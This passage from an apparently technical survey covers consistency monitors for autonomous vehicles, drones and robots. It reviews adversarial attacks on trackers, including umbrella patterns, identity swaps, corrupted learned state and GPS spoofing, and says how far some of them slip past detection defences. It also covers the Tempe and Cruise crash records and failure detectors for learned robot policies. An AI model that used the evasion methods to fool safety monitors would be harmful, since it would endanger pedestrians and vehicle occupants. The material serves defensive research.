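| Attack adapted to the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The attack quadrupled the alarm rate, from 0.7% on Xie and colleagues' own videos to 2.8%. They point out that 2.8% is below the false-alarm rate of about 5% in PercepGuard's tests on driving videos, but 0.7% is the fairer baseline because a designer would set the alarm for the drone's normal surroundings. A monitor that counted alarms over a long period could in principle detect the increase, but the difference is small and the drone may arrive before the monitor detects it.

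The VOGUES result is less clear. An alarm rate of 52% is far above normal, so the attack did not really escape detection. Xie and colleagues argue that a drone has to tolerate umbrellas, and a plain umbrella triggers even more alarms. This is a fair objection to VOGUES as an alarm, because its operator could not tell an attack from an ordinary umbrella, but it does not show that the attack looks normal. The researchers also had to retrain part of VOGUES because its developers had not released that part, so the original might perform differently.

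The third defence, VisionGuard, checks whether the vehicle's own movement is smooth. In a simulator, the attack triggered no alarm at any threshold, even at those where a normal flight did. The drone approached steadily, as it would when following a person walking away. This test used only one attacked flight and one normal flight, each about 13 seconds long.

Adapting the pattern to PercepGuard or VOGUES weakened the attack only a little. For one of the four networks, the attack's score fell from 78.7% to 76.8% with the PercepGuard constraint and to 69.4% with the VOGUES constraint. For another network, the score rose.

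All these tests of defences were digital or simulated. Xie and colleagues tested umbrellas on real drones, but without any of the three defences. The best patterns, designed with full knowledge of the tracking network, drew a hand-carried drone to within half a metre every time. An umbrella also worked on three commercial drones whose software the researchers could not inspect. It caused crashes in six of ten flights with one model and eight of ten with another, and drew the third to within nine metres in six of ten. Only one of the printed patterns succeeded on these drones, and it was not one of those adapted to pass the checks.

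### Attacks on identity and memory

Some attacks leave the sensor data untouched. Wang and colleagues had one pedestrian move so that a tracker would give that pedestrian's identity number to somebody else nearby. A surveillance operator might then follow the wrong person, and a car's prediction module would forecast one pedestrian's path from another's history.

The attack exploits the way trackers pair detections with tracks. They choose the pairing with the smallest total distance between detections and predictions. Let $a$ and $b$ be the detected positions of the attacker and the other person, and $T_a$ and $T_b$ the positions that their tracks predict. The tracker swaps the two identities if

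$$d(a,T_b)+d(b,T_a) < d(a,T_a)+d(b,T_b).$$

Suppose both people are on the same line, with $T_a$ at 10.3 metres and $T_b$ at 10.1. The attacker has just slowed down abruptly and is at 10.0 metres, while the other person is at 10.2. The correct pairing has a total distance of 0.4 metres and the swapped pairing has 0.2, so the tracker swaps them. The swap also hides evidence of the slowdown, because the attacker's innovation would have been 0.3 metres under the correct pairing, but both innovations are 0.1 after the swap. The tracker always selects the pairing with the smallest total distance, so a monitor that runs after the pairing receives innovations that are too small.

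In the CARLA driving simulator, where the attacker could calculate each step, the method always succeeded against SORT. The same movements succeeded 45% to 93% of the time against five other trackers, depending on the tracker and the scene. Without an attack, the trackers assigned identities to the wrong person in at most 16% of cases.

People who followed a simple rule of thumb in real surroundings, knowing nothing about the tracker, mostly did less well. In the main comparison of six trackers, their best success rate was 45%, against Deep OC-SORT, which made the same mistake in 14% or 20% of ordinary encounters, depending on the scene. Outside that comparison, they succeeded 50% to 75% of the time against DeepSORT, the tracker by Wojke and colleagues, but it also confused people in 22.5% to 40% of ordinary encounters. No attack succeeded against StrongSORT, which also compares appearance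 and adapts its noise settings, except in one scenario where both people wore similar clothes and 15% of attacks worked. Comparing appearance did not help every tracker, because an overlapping box can contain parts of both people.

Instead of a Kalman filter, some newer trackers use a neural network that carries a set of numbers for each object from frame to frame, summarising how the object looks and moves. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked this learned state in two ways. One attack crowds real objects out of the tracker's limited list by filling it with false objects that appear to persist. The other corrupts the numbers stored for real objects so that the tracker can't use them to recognise those objects in the next frame.

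On videos of dense crowds, the second attack reduced one tracker's score on a standard measure from 69.6 to 37.7 out of 100 and increased identity switches tenfold. In one example, falsifying a single frame made a tracker lose everyone in view. It began tracking people again only 15 frames later, although the very next image was normal. With this attack, the error persists in numbers with no stated physical meaning, rather than in a stored velocity that an engineer can inspect, as in tracker hijacking. There is also no innovation to test.

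The tracker's learned state did not fully protect it from older attacks either. An earlier hijacking method lowered its score to 57.2, but lowered another tracker's score by only about one point. Bouzidi and colleagues assumed the attacker had full access to the network, and they needed about three seconds to compute each altered frame, so the attack could not have run live on their equipment. They also simulated physical interference with the camera by sound or electromagnetic waves, which usually had smaller effects. The study compared attacks and trackers, so it is weak evidence about monitors. A rule that counts tracks would detect that every person had vanished at once, but it could not restore the lost tracks.

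### Evidence that the attacker does not control

Apollo already had evidence about its position that false GPS signals did not affect, because its lidar locator compared the surroundings with a map. The filter discarded this evidence because it checked each sensor against an estimate that the attacker had already moved. Data from another sensor added to the same filter could be discarded for the same reason. The difference between the GPS and lidar positions, computed before either reaches the filter, would include the whole false offset. This comparison would not identify the faulty sensor, and it would work least well when the lidar position is uncertain, which is the condition FusionRipper exploits.

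Shen and colleagues propose lane markings as a further source of evidence. A car that is about to leave its lane is visibly off-centre in its own camera image, whatever position the filter estimates. If a camera measured the car's position in the lane with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the 90 centimetres needed to leave a local road would amount to 4.5 standard deviations. However, markings wear away, cars change lanes on purpose, and other researchers have shown attacks on lane detection itself. Markings also repeat, so a car that has moved over by exactly one lane looks centred again. The monitor would therefore have to detect the deviation while the car is moving over and keep the alarm active afterwards. When Shen and colleagues wrote, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras. Shen and colleagues did not measure how well the check would work.

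In PercepGuard's own tests, the version with speed data caught nearly all adaptive attacks, but fewer when the attacker also falsified the speed data. A range finder might similarly expose the umbrella attack, since it would show the person getting closer while the box suggested the opposite. None of the three defences that Xie and colleagues tested measures the distance to the person. Wang and colleagues suggested using depth measurements to separate two people who overlap in the image, but did not test this.

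Lou and colleagues measured several defences against one attack. The table gives the share of forecasts that crossed the victim's planned path.

| Defence | Forecasts crossing the planned path |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Retraining the prediction network on attacked examples | 35% |
| Heading check, with impossible states replaced | 25% |
| Random variation in the perception network, five runs | 18% |

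Randomisation worked best. The attacker has to place the boards in advance to produce a particular response from the perception network, and random variation makes that response harder to predict. However, randomisation requires running the network several times for each scan, which may be too slow for a moving car. The 18% may also be optimistic if attackers prepare for randomness, since Xie and colleagues note that randomly transforming the input offers little protection against an attack optimised to work on average over many transformations. Retraining helped least and increased the network's forecasting error in normal scenes from 2.18 to 2.22 metres.

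Even perfect detection would not by itself make the vehicle safe. Shen and colleagues point out that a car without a trustworthy position estimate can neither reach its destination nor reliably find the hard shoulder, and may have to stop in a motorway lane. An attacker who only wanted to stop the car would then have succeeded.

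## What crash investigations and recalls show about deployed vehicles

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, although its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian it had tracked for more than half a minute, then dragged her along the road. Neither system had reported a sensor or software failure beforehand, but both lost or failed to use information about where the pedestrian had just been. The official records are detailed enough to estimate when a temporal consistency check might have raised an alarm.

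### Tempe: a track history that kept disappearing

The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. At about ten in the evening, a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the system classified her and where it predicted she would go.

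| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
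| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it assigned no goal to unknown objects. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a walking woman as stationary at each change, and when the class stayed the same for a moment, it treated her as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the left lane. None of these predictions put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

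At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian, treating her as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the system detected an emergency.

A monitor could have compared these forecasts with her later positions. Suppose she walked at 1.4 metres per second and the lidar's position noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. One second after a static forecast, she would be 1.4 metres from the predicted position, or almost five standard deviations. The forecast made at 5.2 seconds could then have triggered an alarm by about 4.2 seconds. But the monitor would have needed its own record of her positions. If it had started a new track at every change of class, it would have had little to compare while the class kept alternating. A check on her movement alone would have found nothing unusual, because she was walking steadily and the error was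 in the forecast.

### When an alarm on unstable classification would have fired

A simpler monitor would count changes of class. The lidar-based class first changed 4.2 seconds before impact, from unknown to vehicle. Such changes are common as a car approaches a distant object, so an alarm on every one would probably be useless. A rule requiring three changes within two seconds would have fired between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. NTSB does not give the time of each change in that interval.

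Even at the latest of these times, 2.7 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped in time. It was about 52 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

If the alarm had only alerted the operator, its timing would have mattered more. An operator who took two seconds to look up and brake hard could have stopped the car after an alert at 3.8 seconds, but not after one at 2.7 seconds.

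It is less clear that the car should have braked, because at that point the alarm would have shown only that the system's classification of an object outside the car's path was unstable. A milder response would have had fewer drawbacks than hard braking. Slowing at 2 m/s² from 2.7 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 31 mph and given the pedestrian another third of a second to clear the lane.

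### One second without braking

When the system recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

After the delay, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design did not allow maximum braking just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

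Removing the delay would not have helped much by itself. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. If it had braked at once with the same limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. Uber later raised that limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. With the higher limit and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

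Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that this had removed a layer of safety. It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

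After the crash, Uber removed the delay and changed path prediction to use all of an object's earlier positions, even when its class changes. It then ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that this version correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The new version also contained other changes, and correct classification would have helped on its own, so the test does not isolate the benefit of keeping earlier positions.

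Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, and the tests had resumed on a one-mile loop.

### San Francisco: a pedestrian lost from tracking

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the lane of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Cruise (2024) released a heavily redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined Exponent's timelines with those in a law firm's report.

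| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian, whom the robotaxi is tracking correctly |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses her track; later detections are intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in its lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off and drags her |
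| 5.8 | A difference in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The robotaxi braked because it detected occupied space ahead, although it was no longer reliably tracking a pedestrian there. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan had hit her about two seconds before that point, so the calculation is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

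A temporal consistency check could have raised an alarm twice in those two seconds, first when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. She had been moving at 2.6 mph, and the Nissan was travelling at 21.7 mph. If she suddenly took on most of the Nissan's speed, her position a tenth of a second later would have been almost a metre from a constant-velocity prediction. The measurement would have been correct despite the large innovation, so the right response would have been to keep it and slow down.

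The other chance came when the track disappeared. At ten frames a second, a rule requiring three consecutive misses could have fired about 1.7 seconds before impact, or 0.9 seconds before the braking deadline. But the intermittent detections might have kept resetting the count, and the public version of Exponent's analysis does not give the exact times of those detections.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

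After a collision, Cruise's software used the latest tracking data to determine which side of the vehicle had been hit. Just before the impact, the relevant lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The detections were inconsistent and the track did not match her real position, so the software placed her beside the vehicle. It classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop.

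The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but an error in its map hid this. According to Cruise, the map error contributed to the movement but was not a leading cause.

Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of the second movement, because after a collision the software treats every object other than a vehicle the same way it treats a pedestrian. An alarm for unstable classifications might have helped in Tempe, but it would not have corrected the false position here. Checking the track against the camera images might have corrected it, since a side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout.

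Koopman argues that the robotaxi had enough recent history to suspect that it had hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her, and that it should at least have waited for a remote operator before moving. It waited about a twentieth of a second, while remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact. A monitor could apply a similar rule without knowing exactly where the person was, by keeping the vehicle stopped if a pedestrian was within a few metres seconds ago and no sensor has since shown the person leaving.

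A different consistency check eventually stopped the robotaxi. The software compared the rotation of the left rear wheel with that of the other wheels and accumulated the difference, much as CUSUM accumulates innovations. The check triggered a stop, without identifying the trapped pedestrian, about four seconds after the robotaxi started dragging her. The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before it came to rest. Koopman notes that it might have continued for up to 100 feet without the check.

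Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that November, covers 950 driving systems. Cruise updated the subsystem that detects collisions and chooses the response, and stated that the robotaxi would have remained stationary with the update. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise's description of the remedy does not mention any change to how the vehicle tracks pedestrians before a collision.

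### A bus and a towed truck

Keeping old information for too long can also cause a crash. Cruise's earlier *Equipment Recall Report* (April 2023) describes a collision with an articulated bus, whose front and rear sections are joined by a flexible connection. The robotaxi initially detected both sections. The bus then pulled into the robotaxi's lane, and its rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward and pull the rear section along. The robotaxi braked too late and hit the back of the bus. Cruise updated all 300 affected systems two days after the crash.

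The rear section was visible, so its movement contradicted the forecast. Suppose the bus braked at 2 m/s² and the position measurements had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A forecast of constant speed would be off by one metre (two standard deviations) after one second and four metres (eight standard deviations) after two. An innovation test would probably have flagged this. Cruise does not give the braking rate or the distance between the vehicles, so it is unclear whether the alarm would have come in time.

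In Tempe, the software discarded the pedestrian's history too readily, while here it gave an old observation too much weight. A monitor that compares forecasts with new measurements could help in both cases, whereas simply keeping more history would have helped only in Tempe.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions with a towed pickup. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo updated the software in 444 vehicles.

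If the software kept predicting that the pickup would turn out of the way, CUSUM might have detected the error, but this is conjecture because Waymo does not explain how the predicted and actual motion differed. An alarm in the first robotaxi would not have helped the second unless the vehicles shared it.

### Crashes and recalls caused by false alarms

In October 2021, a consistency check on location data caused a Pony.ai test car to crash in Fremont, California. According to Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), the check wrongly treated a tiny rounding error as a location mismatch and shut down the driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a street sign on the median, but nobody was hurt.

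Pony.ai corrected the check that evening. The recall covered only three vehicles, but the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) called it the first recall of an automated driving system, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Shutting down is dangerous when nothing else can immediately take over the steering. The false alarm would have been harmless if the software had only recorded it.

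False estimates of motion can also trigger emergency braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) covers 11,704 cars with a software update that interrupted communication between two computer chips, so neural networks that process video could run less consistently than intended. The networks sometimes output negative velocities for nearby vehicles, which led to false collision warnings and braking. A check that compared each velocity with the change in position might have caught these errors, as it did for many of the altered tracks in Dalevi and Sjöberg's tests, but it would have had to do so before the brakes responded.

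Tesla received complaints the next morning. As an immediate measure, it disabled collision warnings and automatic braking on affected cars, so drivers temporarily lost protection from real hazards too. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the defect.

Hyundai had a larger problem with unexpected braking. OECD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Vehicles Due to AI Braking System Malfunction* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports 376 complaints, four crashes and four injuries. It attributes the braking to a software defect in the collision-avoidance system but does not say whether tracking was involved. These cases support Uber's concern about false alarms but do not justify its decision to suppress braking without an adequate backup.

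### Recalls from 2025 and 2026

More recent recalls of automated driving systems mostly describe other problems. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes robotaxis that correctly yielded to a school bus but could then set off too early because they had determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns robotaxis that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed down without stopping. The detections were correct in both cases, so there was no perception error for a monitor to detect.

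Other defects involve perception, but not necessarily sudden changes. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 robotaxis that might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. If the software misses the smoke in every frame, its outputs remain consistent over time. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes robotaxis that could enter motorway construction zones at speed. Waymo says the software may either fail to recognise the zone or give priority to avoiding other hazards.

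Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* lists mislabelled double-parked vehicles among several reasons why its robotaxis crossed lane lines unnecessarily. A temporal consistency check might have detected the wrong labels if they kept changing, but Zoox does not specify whether they did.

In August 2026, Avride recalled 223 driving systems that could change lanes or veer without keeping a safe distance (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement*, 2026). According to Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), this could happen with little warning, leaving the operator on board much less time to intervene. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the system was too assertive and not competent enough at such manoeuvres. Neither NHTSA nor Avride attributes the problem to tracking, and the cause could equally be how the software plans its movements.

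### Missing cases and missing numbers

Crash and recall records contain failures, so they cannot show how often a monitor succeeds. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 dangerous errors and the other five lead to crashes. The public record would contain the five crashes and none of the 95 successes.

The published findings of an investigation can leave out many possible perception failures. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed its investigation of Cruise, lists 2,759 relevant reports identified by the company, 1,113 of which involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these conflicts ended in a collision and three caused an injury. The other 1,108 could include many cases in which the software lost track of a pedestrian and detected the person again in time, but NHTSA does not break them down. Cruise has since ceased operations.

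Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. They write their own recall reports, and the reports cited here give no detection or false-alarm rates for any monitor. In the Tempe investigation, Uber supplied the data and ran the simulation of its improved software. Koopman recommends assuming that both published reports on the San Francisco crash present Cruise as favourably as possible.

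It is also easy to choose a hypothetical alarm rule that fits a known crash. A rule that flags any object whose class changes three times within two seconds would have flagged the pedestrian in Tempe, but it might also flag dozens of bushes and parked cars an hour. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in the year and a half before the Tempe crash, but its car was the striking vehicle in only two, which is far too few to test the rule. Estimating the rule's false-alarm rate would require logs of ordinary drives, in which an object's class changed and nothing happened.

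## Tests on robots with explicit beliefs or learned policies

Crash records omit most of the cases in which a monitor succeeds, but in a laboratory, researchers can repeat the same robot task many times and count both the errors a monitor catches and its false alarms. Temporal consistency checks apply most directly to a robot with an explicit belief state, which assigns a probability to each situation the robot might be in. Many newer robots instead use a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements, so a monitor for them has to compare something other than explicit beliefs.

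### A robot in the wrong room

Suppose a robot is in a kitchen, but its belief state gives a probability of 98% to the office next door and only 2% to the kitchen. As in the earlier corridor example, the robot can calculate in advance how probable any sensor reading $z$ is:

$$p(z) = \sum_s b(s)\,p(z \mid s).$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability that the robot assigns to situation $s$, and $p(z \mid s)$ is the probability of the reading $z$ in that situation. A common surprise score is $-\log_2 p(z)$, in bits. It is zero for a reading that was certain and rises by one bit each time the probability halves. Like the innovation in a Kalman filter, it compares a reading with what was predicted.

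The robot's range sensor now reports a wall less than a metre ahead. According to the map, this reading has a probability of 5% in the office and 90% in the kitchen. The predicted probability of the reading is therefore 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.067. The table shows what happens if the robot moves a little and gets two more readings with the same probabilities.

| Reading | Predicted probability | Surprise | Probability of the kitchen afterwards |
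|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 3.9 bits | 27% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.8 bits | 87% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.3 bits | 99% |

The belief corrects itself here, so a monitor adds little. A monitor matters more if the belief state gives the kitchen zero probability. Multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero, so the robot stays certain that it is in the office. The only sign of a problem is then the surprise score, which is 4.3 bits for every such reading.

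Suppose the two rooms have the same layout, and a reading of a nearby wall has a probability of 90% in both. The surprise is only 0.15 bits, and the belief stays at 98% for the office however many of these readings the robot takes. A stricter threshold would not help, because the robot should expect the same reading in either room. The robot has to move to a place where the rooms differ, or use a sensor that can tell them apart.

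### Recovery in particle filters

A robot in a large building has too many possible positions to list, so a particle filter represents the belief state as a set of guessed positions, called particles. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the filter gives less weight to particles that don't fit the sensor readings, and that these vanish when it draws a new set. After a while, one room, such as the kitchen, may have no particles left. If someone then carries the robot there, which engineers call the kidnapped robot problem, the filter can't recover because it has no particles near the robot's true position. The textbook's remedy is to add some random particles at every step.

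*Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar, 2026) adds random particles only when the sensor readings become improbable. The small drone it describes has four sensors that each measure a single distance. The filter calculates how likely the readings are for each particle and averages the results to get $\bar{\ell}_t$, which corresponds closely to the predicted probability in the two-room example. It must take this average before it normalises the weights, because normalised weights always add up to one, however badly the particles fit the readings. It then updates two running averages, $\bar{\ell}_{\text{fast}}$ and $\bar{\ell}_{\text{slow}}$. Each update moves the fast average towards $\bar{\ell}_t$ by a fraction $\alpha_{\text{fast}}$ of the gap between them, and the slow average by a much smaller fraction, $\alpha_{\text{slow}}$.

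When the fast average drops below the slow one, the filter replaces a share of the particles with random ones:

$$p_{\text{random}} = \min\left(\nu,\; \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\bar{\ell}_{\text{fast}}}{\bar{\ell}_{\text{slow}}}\right)\right),$$

where $\nu$ is an upper limit. Suppose $\alpha_{\text{fast}}$ is 0.1, $\alpha_{\text{slow}}$ is 0.01, and the average likelihood falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when someone moves the drone. After five updates the filter replaces 28% of the particles, and after ten it replaces 45%, if the limit allows. But if the likelihood stays at 0.2, the slow average falls too. After 500 updates the share is down to 2%, because the filter now treats the poor fit as normal.

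The same filter discards readings that don't match the map, since they may come from people or other moving obstacles. It judges the match from its previous position estimate. If that estimate is badly wrong, all four readings may fail, leaving the recovery mechanism with no data. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar acknowledge that this may delay recovery, although it happened rarely in their experiments. They suggest readmitting all the readings after several such updates in a row. A partial rejection could be harder to notice, because if one reading happens to fit the wrong position, the filter calculates the likelihood from that reading alone and the result looks normal. This resembles the lock-out in drone autopilots. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (2011) describes a similar procedure that is reasonable when the belief is correct but prevents the robot from detecting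 that it is lost.

Finding a robot's correct position again can take much longer than detecting that the estimate is wrong. *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (2026) tested nav2-amcl, a widely used particle filter, by putting a robot down in ten different places in each of three environments. Each test immediately triggered a search of the whole map, so the filter did not have to detect the move itself. It found the robot's position in seven of the ten placements in one environment, two in another and none in the third, and successful searches took almost a minute on average. In *A Biologically Inspired Global Localization System for Mobile Robots Using LiDAR Sensor* (2021), a particle filter needed 60 seconds to recover from a short displacement and did not recover from a long one.

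### Surprise as a reason to reassess

The raw probability of a reading can mislead. A sensor that reports distances to the nearest centimetre has hundreds of possible readings, so even the most likely one may have a probability of only 1%. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, therefore use the surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the observed one:

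$$SI(e) = \int_{p(E)<p(e)} p(E)\,dE.$$

The surprise index runs from zero (most surprising) to one. For a single quantity with a Gaussian prediction, an index below 0.05 is the same as an NIS above 3.841. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for the Gaussian case and applies it to a spacecraft steered by a learned agent, where the index indicates how well the craft follows its required orbit.

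Conlon and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that had to reach one of three goals without hitting too many craters. Before setting off, the robot simulated the journey and stored what it expected to observe at each step. On the way, it compared the craters and dust zones within its sensor range with those predictions. If the index for either fell below 0.05, the robot ran new simulations from its current position, recalculated its chance of success at each goal, and switched goals if another was now better.

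The robot attempted 100 deliveries in each condition. When the obstacles stayed in place, the surprise check made no difference. When they moved at the tenth step without the robot's knowledge, the robot with the check completed significantly more deliveries than one that assessed its chances only at the start. In a second experiment, the robot's confidence rose when obstacles disappeared and fell when new ones appeared.

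The check suits this purpose because a false alarm wastes only some computing time, and a surprise can mean that things are going better than expected. But the test conditions were favourable, because the robot's model of its own movement was exactly right and only its map of the obstacles was out of date. Conlon and colleagues also did not compare the check with reassessing at regular intervals, which might have worked as well while using more computing time.

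### Comparing successive plans

Newer robots often learn from human demonstrations. A neural network called a policy receives camera images and outputs movements, and its belief about the situation is only implicit in its internal activity. Many of these policies produce a short plan instead of a single movement. The robot carries out the first few steps, takes a new image and makes a new plan, so the end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one. If the task is going as expected, these overlapping parts should roughly agree. A monitor can use the old plan as a prediction and check it against the new plan, which serves as the measurement.

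Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, introduced a monitor based on this comparison, called STAC. At each step it samples many plans from the policy and measures the statistical distance $D$ between the old and new sets where they overlap. It then adds up the distances since the start of the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\left(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\right).$$

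Here $k$ is the number of steps the robot carries out from each plan, $j$ is the number of new plans so far, and $\bar{\pi}$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ are the overlapping parts of the old and new sets. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the final scores from a set of successful runs. Unlike CUSUM, the sum has no allowance for ordinary variation, so a successful run that takes unusually long may trigger an alarm.

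In a simulated task in which two robots closed a box, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. On a real robot pushing a chair, it caught eight of ten failures and raised a false alarm in one of ten successful runs. In these tests the robots mostly failed by moving erratically.

STAC detected only 44% of failures when the policy made consistent plans that did not solve the task, such as putting an object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model to check video of the run for signs of progress. Together the two monitors detected 93% of these failures, but the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o, one of the two vision-language models they used, averaged 14 seconds per response. Agia and colleagues considered this delay acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs an immediate response.

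### Several good options, or confusion

Plans can also disagree when nothing is wrong. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a policy learned from many people may sample a left-hand plan at one moment and a right-hand plan at the next. The table shows three simplified cases, in which the distance is the change in the probability of passing on the left.

| Probability of passing on the left in successive plans | Situation | Distance between the distributions | Chance that two sampled plans disagree |
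|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | The obstacle is far away and either side is fine | 0 | 50% |
| 50%, 100%, 100% | The robot has started to the left and continues | 0.5 once, then 0 | 0% |
| 90%, 10%, 90% | The policy switches back and forth | 0.8 each time | 82% |

A monitor that compares single plans raises false alarms in the first case, while STAC does not. Over ten comparisons, the robot that commits to one side scores a total of 0.5 and the confused one scores 8. The spread of the plans at one moment would be a poor sign of failure, because it is widest in the harmless first case. In a simulated pushing task with several valid solutions, Agia and colleagues found that plans were widely spread in both successful and failed runs, and that only STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90%.

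Comparing distributions can also miss inconsistent behavior. If the probabilities stay at 50% as the robot approaches the obstacle, the distance between successive distributions remains zero, but the robot may swerve left and right as it carries out one sampled plan after another. Comparing the sampled plans would detect this.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) monitors vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Its score compares the plan the robot has begun to carry out with the next one and divides the difference by the robot's speed, since a small change matters more during slow, precise work. Because robots also replan in successful runs, the method smooths the score heavily, so that each new value keeps 90% of the previous one. This filters out a single change of plan, but the score then takes seven new plans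 to reflect half of a sudden increase.

The tests covered two models on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each. Scores are the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a random one scores the share of runs that fail. The plan comparison scored between 0.60 and 1.00. It did better than STAC in nine of the twelve combinations of model and task, and in ten it did better than the spread of plans at a single moment. In simulation the results depended on the model. STAC averaged almost 1.00 with one model and 0.45 with the other, while the simpler comparison averaged 0.96 and 0.75. STAC was also too slow to run live in these tests, because it needed 32 sampled plans at each step.

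The comparison was less effective when a robot kept retrying the same movement. Seligmann and colleagues therefore combine it with a single-input check, which tests whether the network's internal activity resembles its activity on the training data. The combination can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a plan comparison with the size of the planned movements, since large corrections often come before a failure. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to turn the two signals into a probability of failure. They then tested it on simulated tasks outside its training data, using only the first quarter of each run. It scored between 0.71 and 0.76 at ranking failed runs above successful ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The plan comparison alone scored between 0.65 and 0.74.

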